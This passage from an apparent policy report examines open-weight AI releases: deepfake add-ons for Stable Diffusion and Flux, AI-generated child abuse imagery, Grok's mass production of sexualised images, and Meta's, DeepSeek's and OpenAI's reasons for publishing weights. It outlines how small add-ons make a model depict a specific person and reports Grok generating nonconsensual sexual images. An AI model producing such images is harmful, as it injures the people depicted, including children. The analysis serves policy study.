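GitHub, a site for sharing software, bans AI projects that promote or support the creation of sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges a project in context, including how its makers describe it and which websites they link to. This helps the site tell a research tool from an openly abusive one, but a developer can also make a harmful project look respectable by describing it carefully. GPT-4chan would have been a hard case because Kilcher's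 description emphasised research and warned against careless use.

Hugging Face still relies heavily on users to report problems after models are published, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful services. Some developers disguise words in their descriptions to avoid detection, and others keep copies of models that hosting sites have removed. A partner of Hugging Face also scans models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. These scans protect the person who downloads a model from a computer attack, but they don't protect others from what that person does with the model.

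In July 2026 the US senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review it carried out before image-editing tools on its site became public. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) cited a study of nearly 500 Spaces, apps that people can use in a browser on Hugging Face. Only 3 percent showed signs of checking their output, and none checked users' requests. Hugging Face had reportedly said it was technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole site. It can still take down a Space that people misuse, which it cannot do with model weights they have already downloaded.

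Another developer has since published two models under the name GPT4chan, made by retraining open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. *GPT4chan Series Release* describes training data from 4chan boards other than /pol/. But Hugging Face also hosts Exulan's *pol-2014-2025-packed*, a collection of /pol/ posts prepared for training models, which people can download if they agree to share their contact details.

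## Stable Diffusion (2022 to 2026): public weights and sexual deepfakes

Kilcher's critics could not name anyone harmed by GPT-4chan's weights, but there is much more evidence of harm from Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Its weights became public in August 2022, eleven weeks after Kilcher's video. Hobbyists have since adapted it and later open-weight models to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of identifiable people. Many of these pictures are sexual, and nearly all of these adapted models depict women.

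### Twelve days from researchers to everyone

A team led by Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich built Stable Diffusion, with support from EleutherAI and others, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Stability AI, a start-up, handled the release. On 10 August 2022 it offered the weights to researchers, and just over a thousand received them, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). It published the weights for everyone twelve days later, on 22 August, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months to move from a restricted release of GPT-2 to a full one.

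Stable Diffusion's best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was available only through OpenAI's service, where filters blocked pictures of public figures and other content the company considered too toxic. Stable Diffusion also came with a filter, but it ran on the user's computer, and Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could readily adjust it. The licence allowed commercial use and made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. Commentators were already worried about fake pictures of public figures before the public release.

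Stability AI said it wanted to let billions of people make art within seconds. It also ran a hosted version of the model and planned to offer an API, so releasing the weights for free advertised a service it could charge for. The release drew attention. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) wrote, "They released the whole thing," and noted that anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home. Eight weeks after the public release, Stability AI raised $101 million, according to a timeline by TokenizedHQ. The company announced the money as funding for open-source AI, though investors may have had other reasons for investing.

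### How a public model comes to depict one person

A general image model can draw a convincing woman, but it can't reliably draw a particular woman whose photographs were rare or absent in its training data. A hobbyist can use a modest set of pictures of her to train a small add-on that can. The add-on is a separate file of adjustments that leaves the original weights unchanged and is small enough to share easily. Anyone who loads it with the original model can then make as many pictures of her as they like, without having her photographs or knowing how to train a model.

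Most add-ons supply something unrelated to real people, such as a drawing style, a cartoon character or a type of building. But other people can add back any celebrities or nudity that the developer leaves out, just as they can add back the pathogens missing from Evo 2's training data.

Add-ons also depend on open weights more than ordinary misuse does. A hobbyist needs the underlying model to train an add-on and to run it, and a company that keeps its weights private can refuse to accept add-ons. Each person who publishes an add-on makes a new release decision, usually without involving the person it depicts.

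### Counting the variants

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models that people had adapted to depict real individuals. They started with Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any pictures with them.

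Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two groups. Actors and musicians made up most of the list, but not everyone on it was a celebrity in the usual sense. More than a thousand of the models carried a tag for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. A small group of uploaders published a large share of the models. One person published 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders published only one each.

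Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs released Flux with open weights in August 2024.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants that depict an identifiable person | 810 (7.3%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of those that depict women | 95% | 97% |
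| Their share of downloads on Civitai | 8.5% | 21% |

The number of these variants that people used for sexual images is harder to determine. Only 257 had names that pointed to both a real person and sexual content. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures were decent. Uploaders therefore had a reason to hint at sexual uses rather than state them. About one in seven of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", while only about one in 300 carried "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work).

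Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, because some people who download a model never use it and others make thousands of pictures. The study could not cover models that people trade privately, so it probably undercounts deepfake variants.

When Flux was released in August 2024, Stable Diffusion had already been public for two years. Even so, uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month, and by December they had reached almost 2,400 a month. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to Flux's better pictures and to cheaper ways of adapting it. The timing alone does not prove this, since uploads were already growing, but the figures suggest that releasing an open image model can add marginal risk even when a worse one is already public.

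### Small payments and a large audience

People who make these models earn very little from them. Civitai users can tip each other in a virtual currency, and the celebrity models had received tips worth about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents per model.

The site also let users post paid requests, called bounties. Soon after they were introduced, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported a request for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined all 4,847 requests publicly listed from October 2023 to January 2025. They found 323 for real people, including 289 for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were openly sexual.

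The average payment was $5.30 for requests without sexual content and $6.00 for sexual ones. At those prices, the 323 requests for real people were worth less than $2,000 altogether, though some requesters also paid privately. About three fifths of all requests were for an add-on rather than a finished picture, and other people can keep using an add-on for years.

Attention may matter more to the makers than money. Civitai displays each model's download count, and an earlier study that Ghosh and colleagues cite found that people who made abusive content there often became more prominent. None of these studies asked the makers why they did it. If most of them do it for status or fun, a fairly small risk of punishment might deter many of them.

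The companies had more to gain. By November 2024 Civitai had about 3 million registered users and had raised more than $5 million from investors. It also sold the currency its users spent on tips and requests. Celebrity deepfakes were only part of what drew people to the site, so it is impossible to say how much of this growth came from them.

### AI-generated images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, has legal permission to search for images of child sexual abuse so that it can get them removed. It counts AI-generated images separately. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the IWF's latest figures for images, and the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives those for videos. *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (CADE Project) gives the figures for children's own reports.

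| What the figure counts | Number | Link to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse images, first half of 2026 | 6,310, against 4,512 in all of 2025 | Unknown |
| AI-generated abuse videos, 2025 | 3,443, against 13 in 2024 | Unknown |
| UK children reporting a faked sexual image of themselves, first half of 2026 | 420, against 397 in all of 2025 | Unknown, and some may not involve AI |
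| Adapted models for making abuse images on one hidden forum, December 2025 | 202 | Direct, because adapted models need the original weights |

The rise in images is real, but partly reflects a low count in 2025. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the total number of images and videos rose by 14 percent that year. Since almost the whole 2024 total was images, the number of images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. The counts also depend on where analysts look. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably miss some of the most realistic ones.

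The IWF's evidence about open models comes from watching offenders talk to each other; it does not trace most images to a particular model. It calls open models "the tool of choice" because they run on a private computer, where nobody moderates or records what the user asks for. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services, including Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. This is good evidence about offenders who are careful to stay anonymous, but weaker evidence about teenagers who use apps to make fake nude images of classmates. The people who run such apps rarely reveal which model they use.

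### Who paid

The people in the pictures were harmed most, and they had no say in the release. Offenders trained add-ons for the model on images of the childhood abuse of a woman now in her twenties, whom the IWF calls Olivia. They gave the add-ons away, so strangers can keep making new images of her. She cannot stop this because nobody can find every copy of the add-ons.

These images also worry people who do not appear in them. In a survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 60 percent of young people said they were worried that someone would use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them.

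Schools have had to deal with pupils as both victims and offenders. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images spread through coordinated groups on the messaging service Telegram, affecting more than 200 schools and universities as well as the military. More than four fifths of the people police arrested were teenagers. Nobody has established how many of the images in these cases came from open models.

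Investigators now have to work out whether the child in an image is real and in danger. Time spent looking for a child who doesn't exist delays help for real children, and if analysts mistake a real image for an AI-generated one, the child in it may be left unprotected. Defendants may also claim that genuine evidence is fake. In February 2025 the EU police agency Europol supported a 19-country operation against a group that distributed entirely AI-generated abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests, but Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the work exceptionally hard.

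Release also burdened the sites that host models, although some of them had profited too. Civitai told Thorn, a child-protection organisation, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built to make abuse images and removed another five to ten such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce realistic pictures of children. Civitai can evidently enforce a rule when it wants to, which makes its slower response to deepfakes of women harder to excuse.

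### What payment companies achieved

In August 2024 Civitai imposed its first serious restriction, a ban on paid requests for pictures of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. The site had a standard warning for requests involving a real person, but it was missing from 42 percent of those that were openly sexual.

Pressure from payment companies had more effect. In May 2025 Civitai lost the ability to accept card payments, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same week, it banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that a second model-sharing site restricted celebrity and pornographic models in July, also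 because of payment companies.

Users soon moved some of the banned models to Hugging Face, whose policy had made consent a central value two years earlier. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them there, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made the rest harder for casual users to find, though private copies remain. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result.

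Payment companies can do this quickly and across borders, but nobody holds them accountable for which content they restrict. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied to every depiction of a real person, however innocent. The second site's restrictions also covered pornography that depicted no real person. Artists who had done nothing wrong lost a place to share their work because banning a whole category was easier than checking for consent.

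### What the law can reach

Most of the new laws target images and the people who make or share them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, of people without their consent. It also gave websites a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. In 2024, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes. By 2026, 45 American states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited images of child abuse.

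Britain has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The ban covers the 202 models on the hidden forum, but not a general model like Stable Diffusion, which has many other uses. The government has moved to let bodies such as the IWF test models for this danger, which is most useful for open-weight models if done before release.

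Legal gaps remain, and they differ by country. As of March 2026, the EU had no uniform ban on AI-generated abuse images, and its member governments had proposed exempting personal use. A US district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such images, though not their production. Open models make these gaps matter more, because a person can make and keep the images at home.

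### Lawful uses, and the comparison with Grok

Deepfakes are a minority use of Stable Diffusion. More than 92 percent of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined did not depict a real person, and on Hugging Face the share was over 99 percent. Designers, animators, teachers and advertisers use image models, and open weights let them adapt a model to their own style without asking its developer. Two versions of Stable Diffusion alone had about 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face in early 2025. Nobody has estimated the value of these benefits or weighed them against the harm to the people depicted in deepfakes, most of whom don't share in the benefits.

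People made fake sexual pictures with Photoshop before Stable Diffusion, and another developer might have published a similar image model within a year or two. The harm added by this one release is therefore smaller than the total harm from open image models. It is unlikely to be zero, because the add-ons made such pictures much easier to produce and Stability AI's main rivals were still keeping their weights private.

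The strongest evidence that open weights are not solely to blame comes from Grok, whose image tools are available only through xAI. The company had built the chatbot into X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users asked Grok in public posts to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and the results appeared on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, 23,000 of which appeared to show children (Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*).

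The estimate covers 11 days and is based on a sample of 20,000 posts out of 4.6 million, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. About 65 percent of the sample was sexualised, which is a solid basis for the overall estimate. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on roughly 100 posts. The researchers did not check whether the people shown had consented. The research group AI Forensics separately analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reported that more than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women.

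We can't tell from these numbers whether open or hosted models do more harm. Hawkins and colleagues counted downloads over two years, the campaign group counted images over less than two weeks, and nobody can count the images people make on their own computers. But Grok shows that a company's control over a model doesn't improve safety unless the company uses it. Grok also made abuse easier than any add-on did, because a user only had to type a reply. The resulting image then appeared publicly, where the victim might see it.

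X could restrict Grok after release, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion because it had published the weights. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, with the power to impose fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). By 15 January, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the tool still produced pictures of real people in swimwear in Britain, France and Belgium that morning, but X could tighten its restrictions further.

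## Meta's Llama (2023 to 2026): why a company gives a model away

Stability AI gave away Stable Diffusion's weights and hoped to earn money from a hosted version. When Meta began giving away its Llama language models in 2023, it had no such service to promote. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and nearly all its revenue comes from advertising. It paid to train the models and then let other companies, including some competitors, use them for free. By late 2026 it was publishing some models and selling access to others, and the difference between the two groups gives some idea of what Meta gains from publishing models.

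### From approved researchers to everyone

Meta announced the first Llama model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. It came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered the weights only for research and approved applicants one by one. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, and anyone could download them.

Sending weights to approved people is much riskier than letting the same people use a hosted service, because any of them can leak the file. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least careful person determines the outcome for everyone. If 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent.

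After the leak, Meta defended its approach, saying it balanced responsibility and openness. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a message in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money.

The spread of the weights also helped Meta. Within weeks, hobbyists had LLaMA running on laptops, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training a version to follow instructions. In a memo leaked that May, a Google engineer argued that Meta had gained the most, because people all over the world were improving its model for free.

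In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, a limit that affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, objected that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

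| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Weights for approved researchers, leaked about a week later |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights for anyone, with some commercial limits |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | The same, including a version with 405 billion weights |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | The same |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Restricted access |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights for anyone, under a standard open-source licence |
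| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Restricted access, through an API and subscriptions |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights for anyone, with commercial limits |

### What Meta gets in return

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, citing both the public good and Meta's business interests.

AI is a complement to Meta's apps, meaning people use the two together, as drivers use petrol with cars. When a complement gets cheaper, people want more of the main product. Shops that can make adverts cheaply may buy more advertising space, and people who can make videos easily may post more of them. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024. If cheaper AI raised that by 1.25 percent, the gain would offset $2 billion in forgone AI sales. But Meta could use its own models without publishing them,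 so this incentive depends on how much free models help its advertisers and users.

Zuckerberg also said, in a passage the technology writer Siegler quotes, that he wanted to prevent competitors from controlling technology Meta relied on. Meta had built its phone apps under Apple's rules, and Entrepreneur reports that Zuckerberg called this experience a major reason for supporting openly released AI.

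Meta also benefits from outside improvements. In March 2023, one developer wrote llama.cpp, a free program that runs LLaMA on ordinary computers, and in October 2026 Meta still recommended it as one of the tools for its new open model. Meta gains from such work only when people share it, and a company that improves Llama can keep its improvements private.

If many companies build on Llama, it may also become a common standard. Chipmakers would then adjust their products to run it well, and Meta could adopt other people's tools without rewriting them. Meta had already published its data-centre hardware designs, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company saved billions of dollars when suppliers standardised on them.

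On a call with investors in February 2024, Zuckerberg said openness helped Meta recruit, because researchers want to work on systems that many people will use. Openness was evidently not enough on its own, since in 2025, when Meta was losing ground to its rivals, it reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million.

Free models also weaken rivals that sell access. Zuckerberg wrote that selling access was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed providers. He advertised that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o, though he did not say that hurting those providers was a goal. He also expected competition to stay so close that releasing one model would not give away a large advantage, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*.

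Meta has said less about money in its more recent explanations. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the essay on AI that Zuckerberg published in August 2026 is 6,542 words long and does not mention advertising.

### Does openness pay for itself?

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), by two economists at the University of Florida, tries to estimate how much of the reward for openness comes immediately and how much comes later. In the paper's model, each company first chooses how open to make its AI model, on a scale up to 1. Outside developers then choose which AI model to build on.

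Openness attracts developers, and the company may profit at once by selling them related services. It can also learn from the faults they find and the training methods they publish, and use this to improve its next model, which attracts still more developers. A company does best at the point where a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

marginal cost = φ × X₁ + ν × X₂

X₁ is the number of extra developers that a little more openness attracts, and φ (phi) is the immediate value of each one to the company. X₂ reflects how much those developers improve the next model, and ν (nu) is the value of that improvement.

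Jamison and Yu used Hugging Face data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They measured a model's popularity by how many developers built on it each month. They scored its openness by hand on six points: weights, licence, training data, design, ease of retraining and ease of running. For quality they used a benchmark index from 0 to 1, on which the best model in the sample scored 0.575.

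For a model of middling quality, going from the lowest to the highest value on one of the six openness scores was associated with nearly twice as much adoption, relative to developers who used none of these models. The association weakened as quality rose, and above a quality of about 0.43, more openness was associated with less adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that the best models are so expensive to run that most people have to rent them from a cloud company anyway.

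Having a hundred more developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of the company's next model. That is large compared with the median quality of 0.169, but the evidence is weak. The estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of a little more openness were less than half its immediate costs, so companies must have expected the rest later. They call these estimates preliminary. Only Qwen had a clear immediate gain. For Meta, they could not tell whether an extra developer was worth anything straight away.

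Jamison and Yu inferred these costs, rather than taking them from company accounts, by assuming that φ was 2.5 and that each company had chosen the level of openness that suited it best. They then estimated φ from the results and got 0.03, about 80 times less than they had assumed. When they fed the new value back into the calculation, the results did not settle on a stable value. Doubling the assumed value of φ doubled the estimated costs and benefits, and lowering it to 1 reduced them to almost nothing. In each case, immediate benefits alone still failed to explain how open the companies were.

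Immediate gains are also hard to separate from later ones, because X₂ is just X₁ multiplied by the quality of the next model and some constants. The formula has no separate term for attracting recruits or damaging rivals, so if Meta published Llama for those reasons, they could appear in the estimate as faith in its next model. Llama 3.2 also got full marks for its licence in the openness scores, although Meta's custom licence should have earned only half marks under Jamison and Yu's own rules.

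### Why the best models stay closed

*Open Sourcing GPTs*, a 2025 paper by Habibi, found that companies may have less incentive to publish a model the closer it is to the best available. A company with one of the best models can charge a lot for access, so it gives up more by publishing the weights. A company that is behind gives up little and needs the help and attention more.

Jamison and Yu looked for a separate disadvantage to publishing near the frontier and found almost none. They think their measure of quality had already captured it, since openness attracted fewer developers to better models. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Habibi's in a theoretical paper, *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their model, a developer with a strong enough system keeps it closed even if openness would greatly improve the developer's reputation.

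Meta's behaviour fits this pattern. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). In April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first of its next family of models, as a closed model (*Introducing Muse Spark*). By September, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to release those of the newer version 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

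Within three days in October, Meta withheld the weights of its most capable models and then published those of a weaker one. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the most capable models were available only through its API and to subscribers of its coding service. Meta described the weaker model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

Meta now sells access to models, so Zuckerberg's claim that free release does not undercut its revenue is weaker than it was in 2024. In November, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) promoted Muse Ember as matching the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Even Muse Spark Open is not free for everyone, because companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate licence to use it, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers,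 open and closed* (2026).

Chinese competition probably helps explain why Meta returned to open weights. When Meta announced the return in August 2026, Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that he said benefited foreign labs (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). Lambert estimates that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta risked losing the advantages of being the common standard if developers everywhere were building on Chinese models.

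Another, more innocent explanation for closing the best models is that they may be the most dangerous. Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason for caution in 2025. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, and reported that the model met the company's thresholds for release. We can't tell from Meta's choices how much safety mattered, because worry about misuse and worry about lost sales would both lead a company to hold back its strongest model. A better test would be whether Meta holds back a model that is dangerous but has little commercial value.

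### How European law rewards openness

The European Union's AI Act gives developers another reason to publish weights. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act exempts them from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

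This can change the decision for a weak model. Suppose a developer would earn 10 by keeping a model closed and 8 by publishing it. If publishing exempts the developer from paperwork that costs 3, the closed model nets only 7, and publishing becomes the better choice. But if a strong model would earn 100 closed and 60 open, saving 3 doesn't change the decision.

Strong models may not get the exemption anyway because, as Constantin points out, it does not cover models that the EU classes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

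Qiu and colleagues add that a developer cannot use the exemption for a model it makes money from. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also rule out licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission. Muse Spark Open's licence would therefore probably disqualify it. Muse Glimmer has a better chance because Meta published it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and it has only 30 billion weights, few enough to run on one good home computer (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*).

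The exemption is therefore most valuable for small models, which companies already have the most reason to publish. This limits the risk that the exemption will encourage a harmful release, but it also limits how much openness the law adds. The exemption also disadvantages companies that build on these models, because they cannot learn from the weights alone how the developer trained or tested a model.

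### Llama and China's military

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies were good at stealing and a model fits on a thumb drive. He thought closed models would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

A little over three months later, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had used Llama. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the army's Academy of Military Science, had described their work in a paper that June. They had further trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights on military conversations to create ChatBIT, which they intended to help gather intelligence and make operational decisions. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or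 whether anyone was using ChatBIT.

Meta replied that its terms forbade military use and that the researchers had no permission. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only about 100,000 conversations, a tiny amount by the field's standards. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

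A licence can do little once the weights are public. In this case, Meta learned of the use from other people and could not stop it. But releasing Llama probably added little risk, because Alibaba had published Qwen models of similar size in 2023 and the researchers could have used one of those instead.

That comparison is less favourable to Meta if it starts earlier. When the first LLaMA leaked, there were fewer good alternatives, and Chinese companies learned from it. The start-up 01.AI, for example, used Llama's design for its own open model in November 2023. Some of the Chinese models that made Llama unnecessary by 2024 therefore drew on Llama. Nobody has worked out how much later they would have appeared without it.

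Stealing a model is also harder than downloading one. A state that badly wants a particular model may manage to steal it, but publication helps many people whom a spy agency would never bother to supply. Six researchers writing a paper, for example, would probably not have had a stolen copy.

By October 2026 China's military had less to gain from an American release. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open below two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. But he has found that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. A release can therefore increase both good and bad uses even when an equally capable model is already available.

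### The costs that Meta does not count

In Jamison and Yu's model, openness is costly to a company because rivals can copy its work and it may lose sales. The model has no term for harm to anyone else. In Commey's notation, χ is zero, meaning the developer bears none of that harm. Qiu and colleagues include what a developer spends on managing the risks of a release, but not the harm that happens anyway.

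| Effect of publishing the weights | Who gains or loses | Does it enter the company's sums? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders improve the next model | The company | Yes |
| Rivals copy the model, or customers stop paying for access | The company | Yes |
| Users get cheaper AI and can keep their data private | Users | Only if this also helps the company |
| Criminals use the model for fraud or break-ins | Victims, and everyone who must improve their defences | Only through lawsuits, new laws or bad publicity |
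| Rivals earn less and cut back on safety tests | The public | No |
| The next developer points to the model as proof that its own adds little risk | The public | No |

The second-to-last row describes a possible effect, and there is no evidence that Llama caused it. The table includes it because Meta would count the damage to its rivals as a gain.

Zuckerberg has discussed harm in public, mostly to argue that openness reduces it. He wrote in 2024 that the starting point should be whether a model helps people do more harm than a quick Google search would (Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*). This was a reasonable baseline for early models, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that Llama 3.1 could compete with the best models in the world. If Llama 3.1 was much more useful than a search engine to programmers and scientists, it was probably more useful to some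 criminals too.

He also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check because they have more computing power. In *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), Zuckerberg made the related argument that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. This may work for a bank that can scan its own software for flaws. It does much less for a pensioner who gets a convincing message from someone pretending to be a relative, because the bank's computers don't scan the pensioner's messages.

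Meta has promised that its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The board could make Meta take more account of dangers that tests can find before release. Any company's board will find it harder to deal with the costs in the last two rows of the table, because they depend on what other developers do next.

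## DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss (2025): each release as a reason for the next

By October 2026 Meta was publishing models partly because Chinese companies had done so. OpenAI had faced similar pressure the year before. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that competed with OpenAI's best. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and argued that it added little danger, partly because similar models were already public. A release can therefore encourage the next one by giving rivals a reason to publish and by making their models look less dangerous by comparison.

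### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and described the training method in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An earlier version, R1-Zero, had reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the researchers collected thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Next they had the model produce more answers and trained it on the good ones, along with other material. A last round of reinforcement learning aimed to make it more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek kept its training data private, so other developers could copy the method but not repeat the training exactly.

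Within days, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's App Store, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’*. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* reported that technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value. Openness was only part of the reason for that loss. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report, linked it to a free assistant that DeepSeek said cost a fraction of what existing services did.

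Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had explained his views on openness six months earlier in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the company lost nothing by publishing papers and models. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned DeepSeek respect and helped attract talent, since researchers felt accomplished when others followed their work. He thought any advantage from secrecy would be temporary, since OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had become less open, Liang replied, "We will not change to closed source."

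Few founders describe the rewards of getting credit so directly, though Liang had an interest in making his company sound attractive to recruits. DeepSeek could also afford to be generous, because Liang's hedge fund paid for the research and the company sold access to its models through an API. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors show that business customers were the company's largest source of revenue. The dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Nothing in the minutes suggests that Liang counted possible harm to outsiders as a drawback of openness, though people seldom raise such subjects when asking for money.

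### How rivals responded

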